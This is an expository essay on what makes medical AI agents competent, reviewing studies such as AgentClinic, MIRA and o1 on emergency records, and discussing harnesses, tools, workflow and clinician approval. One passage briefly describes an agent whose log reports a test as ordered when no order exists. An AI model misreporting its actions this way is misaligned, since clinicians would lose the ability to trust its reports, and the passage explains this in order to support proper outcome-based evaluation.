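# Where the competence of medical AI agents comes from: reasoning, tools, data, workflow and human supervision

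## The parts of a medical agent and the claim about its competence

A medical AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it work through a clinical or research task in steps, such as reading a patient's record, searching a guideline, requesting a blood test and drafting a note. The language model is the same kind of neural network that ChatGPT uses. Unlike a chatbot's software, an agent's software calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it requests and feeds the results back to it. Researchers have built agents for radiology reports, cancer treatment plans, prescription checks and laboratory work. The evidence is still early. *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review by Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), found that it came mostly from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert assessments.

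The idea of a software agent is older than language models. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) cites two definitions from the 1990s. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings required an agent to have autonomy, responsiveness to its surroundings, initiative and social ability. In 1997, Franklin and Graesser required it to sense and act in an environment over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Under either definition, writing fluent text is not enough to make a program an agent.

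A number of writers on medical AI now think that an agent's competence belongs to the whole arrangement of model, tools, data, working procedure and supervising staff. They think it is a mistake to credit the agent's score to the model inside it, as benchmark tables usually do. How far they are right depends on what the parts are and how strongly one reads the claim.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a 34-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and the doctor asks an agent to prepare the workup. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) also uses abdominal pain as its example. It is a good example because the steps depend on one another. The doctor uses the history to decide which blood tests to order, the results help the doctor choose a scan, and doing the steps in the wrong order wastes time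 or harms the patient.

The *model* is the trained neural network. On its own, it has no connection to the hospital and no memory of earlier calls. The *harness*, all the software around the model, builds the model's input from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the triage nurse's note and any results already in. It also fetches the woman's medications and allergies from the electronic health record (EHR), often through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, and the relevant page of the hospital's guideline on abdominal pain. Fetching outside material into the input is called *retrieval*. The model works from the medication list the harness fetches, even if that list is a year old.

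The model then produces text that includes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format. This one specifies the tool for ordering laboratory tests, the patient's identifier, a pregnancy test and urgent priority. The test is sensible because a pregnancy outside the womb can cause exactly this pain and a CT scan would expose a fetus to radiation. Nothing has happened in the hospital yet. In many agents, as Ahn explains, the model only emits the call; the harness executes it, collects the result and adds it to the input for the next step.

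Before executing a call, the harness checks that it is well formed and that the agent has permission to make it. The harness might run a request to read an old result immediately, but an order affects the patient, so here it queues the order for the doctor. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes this as the normal arrangement for supervised agents, which may draft orders, messages and referrals that a clinician must review. The doctor can approve the test, change it or refuse it. If she approves, the harness sends the order to the laboratory and adds the negative result to the model's next input. The model may then propose an ultrasound scan or a call to the surgeons. If she refuses, the harness can pass that on too, and the model will probably propose something different.

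The harness also keeps a log, called the *trace*, of inputs, calls, results and decisions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a developer's guide to testing, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the world. A travel agent program may report that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, in the emergency department, a trace can contain the sentence "pregnancy test ordered" when the EHR contains no order.

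The *workflow* is the order of the steps and their division among models, software and people. In this example, a nurse triages, the agent proposes and a doctor approves. Another hospital might have a rule that every woman of childbearing age gets a pregnancy test before an abdominal CT, and the software would then order the test without consulting the model. The patient would get the same good care, but the test would not be evidence of the model's competence. A *configuration* is one exact combination of model version, harness, tools, data sources, permissions and supervision. Replacing the guideline page or letting the agent order blood tests without asking creates a new configuration, even though the model has not changed.

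### Disagreement over the words

None of this vocabulary is settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, gives the popular formula "Agent = Model + Harness" but notes that people use "harness" in at least two ways. Some mean everything except the model, while others mean only the code that runs the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The broad sense is more useful for asking what the model contributes. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026), a primer for clinicians, also uses the broad sense and adds that when several models work together, the clinically relevant agent may be the entire group.

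Papers disagree more about the word "agentic". Fan and colleagues use "AI agent" for what can be a single component and "agentic AI" for the organised whole. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and includes workflows whose steps a programmer fixed in advance, provided the model makes some decisions within them. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* is much stricter. It requires a system to plan toward a goal, keep track of context, choose its tools, evaluate the results and adapt. Having several agents, external tools or a chain of model calls is not enough. A program that always retrieves prior scans, then fills a template, then drafts a report could therefore count as agentic under the radiology paper's definition but as an ordinary pipeline under the review's.

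Authors use the label "agentic" loosely. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, cite a neuroradiology review in which about 30% of the screened papers called conventional deep learning "agentic", and *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* counted only 12 of its 58 sources as core evidence about agents. If a review includes many fixed pipelines, workflow will look like an important source of competence, because the workflow determines most decisions in a fixed pipeline. Fan and colleagues sensibly selected studies by what each system did, regardless of what its authors called it. They also treat autonomy as dependent on the task, setting and permissions rather than as a fixed property of the model.

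### What the agent is supposed to be competent at

An agent that passes an exam in medicine has shown knowledge. In a clinic, its behaviour also has to be medically meaningful, which means that each step is right for the patient, the care setting can carry it out, and someone responsible can check it. The pregnancy test is right for the woman of 34 but pointless for a man of 70 with the same pain. An MRI scan may be an excellent idea, but recommending one at night is useless if the hospital has no one to run the scanner. If a correct recommendation doesn't show which results it is based on, the doctor has to trust it or redo the work.

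This is more demanding than getting the diagnosis right. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that a correct diagnosis reached through excessive or badly ordered tests is not equivalent to an efficient workup, and they would score agents on appropriate actions, safety and use of resources. They would also accept a range of good pathways, since two competent doctors may investigate the same abdominal case differently. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe the opposite failure, counting a task as failed when an agent identifies the condition correctly but never orders the confirming test or never informs the clinician.

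The definition biases the argument slightly. Training cannot teach a model whether the scanner has staff tonight, so any agent that meets the feasibility condition must get some help from its data. A defender of the model could fairly object that the definition assumes the conclusion.

### Three strengths of the claim

That complaint has most force against the weakest form of the claim. It helps to keep apart three forms that the literature tends to run together:

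- *Influence* (a): parts other than the model affect how well the agent performs.
- *Interaction* (b): the parts affect one another's usefulness, so nobody can add up their separate contributions to get the total.
- *Configuration* (c): testing and approval should therefore attach to a configuration, and a result for the model alone is not enough.

Nearly everyone who writes about medical agents claims that the parts around the language model affect how well the agent performs. In the glossary of a primer mainly about oversight, Kantor writes that the harness does no reasoning of its own but "strongly shapes what the model can do." Fan and colleagues write that reliability "depends on the entire execution chain", by which they mean the choice of tools, the performance of each component, the quality of the evidence, the design of the interaction and the handling of errors. Ahn calls the language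 model "only one component".

Fewer people in medicine argue explicitly that competence comes from the interaction of the parts. Dinc and Ardic come closest. They divide an agent's work into planning, action, reflection (checking its own results) and memory, call these interdependent, and say that the clinical benefits emerge from the four working together. For instance, an agent can't carry out a plan to compare today's blood count with last month's if its memory doesn't contain last month's. But theirs is a viewpoint article with illustrative cases, and they say that no controlled trial has validated the scheme. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating the components both independently and as an integrated workflow, which makes sense only if the two evaluations could give different results.

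Fan and colleagues differ from Dinc and Ardic on configuration. Fan and colleagues warn that an agent may behave differently after a change to its model, knowledge base or tools, and conclude that hospitals need continuous monitoring. Dinc and Ardic leave open whether regulators should validate complete systems or their component capabilities. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about configuration. It describes a clinical use by eight properties, including the condition, the care setting, the task and the AI's authority, and holds that success at one combination "provides minimal evidence" for any other.

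### The objection that the claim is trivial

The parts of a medical agent affect what it can do. Without the tool that orders blood tests, for example, it can't order them. But this doesn't show that the agent's competence lies in the tool, just as a surgeon's skill doesn't lie in the operating theatre, even though the surgeon can't operate without one.

The objection is right if the claim is only that the other parts have some influence. The claim becomes worth arguing about only when it specifies how much they matter, and compared with what. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make such a claim about agents in general in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They claim that on long tasks, with models of roughly equal ability, the choice of harness often changes the score at least as much as the choice of model. They say they would be refuted by an experiment that varied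 both and found that the models accounted for more of the variation in scores. Such an experiment is possible and could prove them wrong, so their claim is not trivial, but it excludes short tasks and comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the rest.

### Interaction as a difference of differences

Write the agent's performance as S(model, tools, data, workflow, people), where S might be the share of test patients for whom it completes an acceptable workup. The harness has no slot of its own because its settings reach into the tools, the data and the workflow. Now hold data, workflow and people fixed, and take two models, A and B, each with and without a drug-dose calculator. The calculator's benefit to a model is its score with the calculator minus its score without. The interaction effect is the amount by which the two benefits differ:

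$$I = [S(B, \text{with}) - S(B, \text{without})] - [S(A, \text{with}) - S(A, \text{without})]$$

If I is zero, the calculator helps both models equally, and one can add its contribution to the model's. If B is better at arithmetic, it may need the calculator less, which would make I negative. But if A keeps entering the patient's weight in pounds when the calculator requires kilograms, B may gain more, which would make I positive. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a harness that emphasises self-checking should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Measured examples exist outside medicine. For example, *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, found that more advanced harnesses help weaker models more.

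Testing the interaction claim therefore requires measuring all four scores. An ablation removes one part from one agent, so it supplies only two of the scores and cannot show whether the part would matter as much with a different model. Each score also needs repeated runs, because a model's output varies between runs. Even then, a nonzero I may result from the scale's upper limit. If B already completes 97% of the workups without the calculator, the calculator can add at most three percentage points.

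The case for testing whole configurations depends on the parts interacting strongly enough to change a decision. For example, two models might swap ranks when the hospital changes the tools, or a model update might improve the agent in one hospital and harm it in another. If the parts interacted only slightly or not at all, a regulator could test each one separately and add the results, and the total would be close enough. Safavi-Naini and colleagues make the much stronger claim that an agent's success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. They derive this claim from the structure of their framework, and testing it would require results from the same agent in many settings. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) is more modest and examines whether the evidence for a claim comes from the model, the agent or a simulated workflow.

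A large interaction also would not mean that every change matters. A hospital that corrects a spelling mistake in its guideline page has, by definition, a new configuration, but that change would not justify repeating a trial.

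## What the language model's reasoning contributes

A language model can bring three abilities to a case, and it may have one without the others. For the 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain, the first is recalling that a pregnancy outside the womb is a possible cause. The second is information gathering, which here includes thinking to ask when she last had a period, since she may not mention it. The third is judging when it knows enough to stop and commit to a diagnosis.

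An exam question mainly tests recall. Its writer has already taken the history, picked out the relevant findings and left out most of the rest, so the mention of a missed menstrual period is itself a strong hint. The candidate still needs skill to interpret the findings, but doesn't have to discover them. The candidate also doesn't have to decide when to stop gathering information, because they must answer straight away and one of the options is right.

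By 2024, recall of medical knowledge was largely no longer the weak point of language models. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, from 2025, sorted by cause 928 wrong answers that seven models gave on difficult gastrointestinal cases. Missing knowledge accounted for 32.3% of the errors of Gemini 1.0 Pro and 19.3% of those of GPT-3.5, but only 4.2% for GPT-4o and none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The stronger models' errors came mostly from ignoring or misreading clues they had been given.

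### AgentClinic: exam questions turned into consultations

In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) built a simulated clinic in which language models play four roles. The doctor agent is the model under test and starts with little more than the patient's complaint. The patient agent is given the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis. A measurement agent holds the examination and test results and releases each one when the doctor requests it. At the end, a moderator agent compares the doctor's diagnosis with the correct one and must recognize equivalent terms, such as "PE" for pulmonary embolism. The doctor normally gets 20 turns, and each question or test request uses one.

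The main set has 215 cases from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Other sets use MIMIC-IV (a database of de-identified hospital records), 120 illustrated case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and case questions in nine specialties. The researchers also translated the exam cases into six other languages.

| Doctor model | Correct on exam-derived cases | Correct on hospital-record cases |
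|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 58.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 37.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 13.5% |

A model's accuracy on the original MedQA questions only weakly predicted its accuracy in the consultations, where in the worst cases accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its level on the exam questions. Three physicians who worked under the same rules averaged 54%, but with a margin of 28.5 points either way, so the study provides almost no evidence about how the models compare with doctors. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the experiments on why the scores fell remain more relevant.

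Lowering the turn limit from 20 to 15 reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 38%, and lowering it to 10 reduced accuracy to 25%. The limit is a setting in the harness, and the model was the same throughout. Part of the loss arose because the doctor agent ran out of turns without offering any diagnosis, so the drop reflects both poor information gathering and a failure to commit to a diagnosis in time. Raising the limit above 20 also reduced accuracy, to 48% at 25 turns and 43% at 30, perhaps because the model handled the longer input less well.

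Schmidgall and colleagues also checked by hand how much of the relevant information GPT-4 had obtained. It had obtained 67% on average, 72% in the cases it got right and 63% in those it got wrong. The difference is modest, so missing facts are unlikely to fully explain the errors, unless those facts were decisive.

The doctor agent's score also depends on which model plays the patient. A GPT-4 doctor scored 52% with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with a GPT-3.5 patient and 46% with a Mixtral patient. GPT-3.5 patients tended to repeat the doctor's question, while a GPT-4 patient who was asked about recent infections mentioned two colds and a stomach bug. With only 215 cases, differences this small could well be chance, and a GPT-3.5 doctor gained only one point from the more forthcoming patient. Still, it would be unwise to trust a ranking based on one patient model.

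The tool experiments showed a much larger effect. Three of the six "tools" are ways of prompting the model: to reason step by step, to do this with a worked example, and to reflect on its own answer. The others are textbook search, web search and a notebook that persists from patient to patient. After a correct diagnosis, the model writes down what worked, and the harness retrieves that note when a similar case turns up. The notebook raised Llama 3's accuracy by up to 19.7 percentage points, to 41.1%, a relative increase of 92%. GPT-3.5 did worse with each of the six tools than with none, and worst with textbook search.

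The same addition helped one model and harmed another, which is a strong interaction effect. The case for notebooks is weaker than this suggests, because Llama 3 started from about 21% and, even with its notes, stayed well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached 56.1% with the same tool. The notebook also depends on learning straight after each case whether the diagnosis was correct, which hospitals often find out weeks later or never.

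### A reasoning model and unprocessed emergency records

The best evidence on the model alone comes from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) on 76 real emergency cases. The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: triage, the first evaluation by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. They all worked from the unedited text of the health record as it stood at each point. Two other attendings scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

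| Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two moments but not at admission. The o1 model dates from December 2024, which makes it old by the standards of late 2026, and it ran without an agent harness. This result is evidence against the view that competence lies mostly in the harness.

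The study also tested how well an earlier version, o1-preview, chose which tests to order next in 136 published NEJM cases. Two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5% of the cases and helpful in another 11%. But clinicians had already worked up those cases and written them out carefully, and choosing the next test at that point is much easier than running the workup from the patient's first sentence.

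The emergency experiment has the same limit. Nurses and doctors had decided what to ask, what to examine and what to write down. o1's accuracy rose by 14.5 points between triage and admission, and hospital staff gathered all the information behind that rise. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was a blinded second opinion and involved no real-time decisions or management of patients. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that he doubted the model would do as well on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

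*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the Boston result, mostly because the two studies scored answers differently. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases presented in stages. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions still worth considering, where they often failed more than 80% of the time. A list got credit only if it had every correct option and no incorrect one, while the Boston raters asked whether it included the true diagnosis or something very close. Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings off. Their finding that models drop alternatives too early may well be right, but a model could fail 80% of the time on that scale and still produce very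 useful lists.

### An agent's beliefs as the tests come in

*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), a Wharton School study, required an agent to order tests and wait for the results, which the Boston model never had to do. The researchers connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a training simulator in which the patient can deteriorate while the player is thinking. The harness clicked the buttons, so the experiment tested the agent's clinical choices rather than its ability to operate the interface. The agent played four cases (low blood sugar, pneumonia, stroke and heart failure) 60 times each.

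On the three emergency-room cases, the agent stabilised the patient in 95.0% of runs, compared with 89.3% for medical students, and its diagnoses were about as accurate as theirs (82.8% against 83.6%). It was also faster, though the students had to find their way through the menus. It talked to the patient far less, completing 22% of the recommended conversation, compared with 62% for the students. It gathered enough information to act, but its tests cost $660 on average on the two cases that the study's one emergency physician completed, compared with $346 for the physician's tests.

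At intervals the researchers asked the model, through a separate channel that could not influence its actions, how probable it found each of the four diagnoses on offer. They measured its uncertainty as Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is 2 bits when all four diagnoses are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one. Entropy fell from 1.38 bits at the first report to 0.74 at the last. In the first two steps, 59.2% of actions moved the probability of the true diagnosis by at least five percentage points; by steps six and seven only 28.9% did. Meincke and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent orders the most informative tests first. It might be. But tests in a random order would tend to produce a similar curve, since each result leaves less uncertainty for the next one to remove, and the study has no random baseline.

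Pneumonia was the exception, with the agent naming the simulator's official diagnosis in only 55% of runs, compared with 94% for students. As results came in, the probability of pneumonia fell from 63.9% to 47.0%, while that of sepsis, a dangerous whole-body reaction to infection, rose from 9.8% to 44.9%. In its written reasoning, the agent said the patient had sepsis caused by pneumonia, which is medically sensible but was not one of the four options.

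The study does not support its claim that the agent's confidence is well calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who gives 70% is right about 70% of the time, so testing calibration requires grouping the predictions by the probability the model gave its top-ranked diagnosis. Meincke and colleagues instead grouped them by the probability it gave the *true* diagnosis, and found 100% accuracy wherever that exceeded 60%. This result was inevitable, because a diagnosis with more than half of the probability is always ranked first. With a new patient, nobody knows the true diagnosis yet, so these figures give a doctor no reason to rely on the agent's stated confidence.

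### How far newer models have closed the gap

Newer models still do worse when they have to find the facts themselves. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two versions of 1,000 NEJM cases. In one version the model received the complete case, and in the other it received a one-sentence referral and was allowed up to 50 questions and test requests. The simulated patient answered only what the model asked. Test results came from the original report, which avoids the risk in AgentClinic that a language model will invent them. Every model was less accurate in the interactive version. Weaker models came much closer to the strongest when the right questions were asked, which suggests that much of the difference between models in a consultation comes from their questioning. The design favours models that investigate as the original doctors did, because a sensible test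 that those doctors never ordered comes back as unavailable.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measured how much accuracy GPT-5.5 loses when it has to request information itself. The test used 181 cases, some from AgentClinic, that the model could diagnose from the full record. The model diagnosed 33.1% of them correctly after three requests and 52.5% after twelve. Ling then showed it each completed case without the diagnosis and had it pick the twelve most useful facts. Given only those facts in a new call, the model diagnosed 77.3% of the cases correctly.

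Only 58.7% of the model's requests produced a new fact; a quarter repeated something already known, and the rest matched nothing in the case. Giving the model a menu of possible requests didn't help (31.7% after three requests, the same as with free questions on those cases). Quantity alone didn't explain the gap, since the hindsight facts still gave a result about 30 points higher when Ling cut them to the same number. In 64.6% of cases, six requests were not enough for the model to obtain the fact it would later rank first. This is consistent with the finding in AgentClinic that total coverage differed very little between right and wrong diagnoses.

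No doctor could reach the 77.3%, however, because it relies on hindsight. Someone who has seen all the results knows which tests were positive, and a model that can already solve the full case can pick the facts that point to its answer. Ling calls hindsight an upper reference, not a usable method. The true shortfall in skill is smaller than the 25 points between the two figures.

GPT-5.5's 52.5% can't be compared with GPT-4's 52% in AgentClinic to judge progress over three years, because Ling used a different mix of cases, removed those the model could not solve in full, and allowed twelve requests where AgentClinic allowed 20 turns. None of these studies tests the models of 2023 and 2026 on the same consultations. They do show that the gap persists in models whose medical knowledge is no longer much in doubt.

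Training can apparently improve how a model gathers evidence. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Given to Gathered Evidence*, trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to choose which scans, organs and visits to inspect in the records of participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It learned first from a larger model's recorded investigations and then from its own attempts. On new participants it beat GPT-5.4 by over 16% and Claude Opus 4.8 by over 10%, in relative terms. All the models had the same access to evidence and the same limits on tool use, so the advantage came from the trained model itself. Some of that advantage may reflect familiarity, because the small model had practised with the same tools and this type of question.

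### Stopping too early

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) identifies a different problem. It gave models a case in pieces over several turns and attributed the loss of accuracy mainly to answering too soon, especially when laboratory results came early. Asking for the diagnosis only at the end restored accuracy almost to the level reached when the whole case was presented in a single question. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ling, because each experiment allowed only one of the two failures. In the multi-turn benchmark, the models received the facts whatever they did, so they couldn't ask poor questions. Ling fixed the number of requests, so GPT-5.5 couldn't stop early.

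When models decide for themselves when to stop gathering evidence, they make a considerable number of errors that they could have avoided by waiting. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examined wrong diagnoses that models had submitted before the evidence was sufficient. When the researchers supplied enough evidence to reach that threshold, the correct diagnosis ranked first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model.

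Sometimes a model should not answer a question. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) deleted the correct option from 500 MedQA questions, and five leading models still chose one of the wrong options 55% to 81% of the time. A student might do the same, since exams reward guessing, but the models' failures on open-ended questions are harder to excuse. They answered inappropriately on an average of 30% of 861 health questions and 78% of 191 queries that physicians had written to elicit such answers. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

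The remedy for a wrong diagnosis depends on why the model gave it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) distinguishes a model that is confident in a wrong diagnosis from one that has low confidence but answers anyway because its training favours being responsive. A harness can intercept low-confidence answers, for instance by sending them to a doctor or making the model ask another question first, but these measures would miss confident errors.

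## How tools turn decisions into clinical actions

A diagnosis helps a patient only when someone acts on it, and in a hospital most actions start as orders in the EHR. Suppose the 34-year-old woman's pregnancy test is negative, an ultrasound shows an inflamed appendix, and the surgeon wants her to have an antibiotic before the operation. If a doctor says "give her some ceftriaxone", a nurse will ask how much and by what route. Ordering software can't infer missing details, so an agent has to supply the drug, dose, route and frequency in exactly the form the software accepts.

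### From "give an antibiotic" to an order

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that a mainly German research team tested in a simulated emergency department. MIRA has 11 tools. Six obtain information: the physical examination, blood tests, urine tests, microbiology, imaging and, for pancreatic cancer only, the results of earlier investigations. Two find and schedule procedures such as operations, one prescribes drugs and one admits the patient. The last, Plan, sends the conversation so far to a second model, which returns a list of next steps. Plan itself does not change the record. GPT-4o runs the consultation and o1-preview writes the plans; both date from 2024 and are now several generations old.

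For the antibiotic, the model should pick the prescribing tool and fill in its fields. In the order "ceftriaxone, 1 g IV every 24 hours", the drug is ceftriaxone, the dose is 1, the unit is grams and the route is intravenous. FHIR splits "every 24 hours" into a frequency of 1, a period of 24 and a period unit of hours.

If a finished call lacks a field or has one of the wrong type, many harnesses return an error message. MIRA's harness also prevents some errors while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. *Token masking* rules out each token that would lead to a value outside the permitted list. If V is the set of permitted tokens, the probability p(t) of each token t in V becomes

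$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in V} p(s)}$$

and every other token gets zero. MIRA therefore can't order a blood test outside the 246 that the sandbox, a test copy of an EHR with no link to a real hospital, has on its list.

Masking guarantees a permitted value, but that value may still be wrong. Suppose each test is a single token, and the model assigns a probability of 92% to a test the hospital doesn't offer, 6% to a second test and 2% to a third. If only the last two are on the list, masking raises their probabilities to 75% and 25%, so the model will probably order the second test, even though it originally gave that test only 6%. With an error message instead, the model could at least revise its choice.

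Once the call is complete, the harness looks up the drug's codes in public databases, so GPT-4o doesn't have to produce them from memory. MIRA uses six coding systems because hospital software needs different kinds of information about the same order.

| System | What a code identifies | Use for the woman with appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| RxNorm | A drug, under one standard name | Recognising ceftriaxone under any brand name |
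| NDC | A packaged drug product sold in the US | Finding the right vial in the pharmacy |
| ATC | A drug's therapeutic class | Finding related antibiotics, for instance in an allergy check |
| SNOMED CT | Clinical concepts of many kinds | Stating that the route is intravenous |
| LOINC | A laboratory test or other observation | Ordering a white blood cell count |
| ICD | A diagnosis or procedure | Recording appendicitis and booking the operation |

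The harness then sends the request to the FHIR server. For a blood test, the server returns the value recorded for the real patient on whom the case is based. In a hospital, the laboratory would need time to run the sample, and a nurse would still have to give the antibiotic. No one had to approve MIRA's orders in the sandbox, but Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start with narrower tasks under a physician's review. In TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), Jakob Kather, who led the team, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and says physicians will always keep ultimate responsibility.

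The team describes MIRA as choosing among more than 85,000 options. More than 80,000 of these are ICD codes for procedures, and the blood, urine and microbiology tests total 450. MIRA never sees the whole catalogue of procedures. It types a description such as "removal of the appendix", a search tool returns the closest entries, and MIRA picks one. The large number therefore mostly reflects the size of the catalogue, and MIRA relies heavily on the search tool to find the right entry.

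### MIRA's results on 574 emergency cases

The cases came from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that AgentClinic also used, and covered eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). MIRA started with the main complaint, questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and treatment, and admitted the patient with a diagnosis. It diagnosed 88.9% of cases correctly, with accuracy ranging from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis.

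Two groups of doctors worked on 311 of the same cases, using the same tools through a graphical interface. One group had four board-certified physicians. The other had four residents and two board-certified physicians, which is closer to the usual staffing of a German emergency department.

| Measure | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
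| Cases with a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of the blood tests in the original record that they also ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

MIRA ordered more blood tests than the doctors but slightly less imaging. The form the doctors used may explain some of the difference in blood tests. It had no ready-made panels such as a full blood count, so they had to tick every value separately, while a model can list thirty codes almost as easily as three.

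The researchers looked at the patients MIRA had diagnosed correctly and counted how many of the procedures in the original record it also requested. It requested all 124 keyhole appendix removals and 90.6% of keyhole gallbladder removals. In the comparison with board-certified physicians, MIRA requested 53.5% of the recorded procedures and the physicians requested 38.3%. Nobody could have scored 100%, because the first day's information did not always show what the patient would need later in the stay. MIRA's prescriptions also followed treatment guidelines more often than the doctors' did, by an average of 35 percentage points compared with the board-certified group.

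A board-certified physician checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions, for 56 patients, field by field. The dose was right in 97.6% of them, the unit in 98.3% and the frequency in 99.1%. The route was most often wrong, though it was still right in 97%. Masking couldn't prevent the route errors, because "oral" is a permitted route even for a drug that has to go into a vein.

A prescription is correct only if every field is correct. The physician found 42 errors, 15 of them in the route of administration, so at least 15 prescriptions were wrong, and as many as 42 if each error was in a different prescription. That is between 3% and 9% of prescriptions, or roughly one to three for every four patients. Many of the errors were probably harmless. A safety review of 56 cases found no dangerous drug interactions, no conflicts with allergies and no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidney function.

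In the main experiment, MIRA couldn't send anyone home because admitting the patient was its only way to end a case. For a separate test, the researchers gave it a tool that could also discharge patients and wrote 80 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, all variants of 20 real ones. Standard clinical scores determined who needed admission. MIRA admitted every patient who did, but also 6 of the 20 patients with pulmonary embolism who could have gone home and 3 of the 22 with pneumonia. An unnecessary admission is usually safer for the patient than a wrong discharge, but a crowded hospital might find it hard to use an agent that admits 30% of the pulmonary embolism patients who could go home.

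### The same model with and without tools

Ferber and colleagues didn't report how GPT-4o would have done on these cases without the tools, so MIRA's results can only be attributed to the whole system. An earlier study from the same group, *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025), did make that comparison for cancer treatment. The researchers gave GPT-4 tools for measuring tumours on scans, predicting mutations from tissue slides, looking up drugs that target a mutation, searching the web and doing arithmetic. The model could also retrieve passages from about 6,800 medical documents. For one patient, it used one tool to outline the tumour on two scans and another to calculate that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14.

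The 20 patients were fictional, though the images were real. The researchers listed 109 statements that an oncologist would expect in the answers, such as a specific combination of drugs. GPT-4 alone supplied 30.3% of them, and GPT-4 with tools and retrieval supplied 87.2%. This percentage measures completeness, although the researchers call it "decision-making accuracy" in the abstract, and a complete answer can also contain bad advice. When four clinicians rated 245 statements from the agent's answers, they judged 16 wrong and another 6 harmful.

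The gain is too large to dismiss as chance, even with 20 patients. Much of it may come from access to information, because without the tools GPT-4 couldn't see the scans. It therefore couldn't know whether a tumour had grown, however well it reasoned about the consequences. The study added the tools and the documents together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

A study of 20 patients, with one run each, gives very little information about rare dangers. Even if an agent made no dangerous mistakes in 20 patients, its true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 14%, because at that rate it would still have about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of handling 20 cases in a row safely. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* reasonably concludes that the study shows technical feasibility, not clinical effectiveness.

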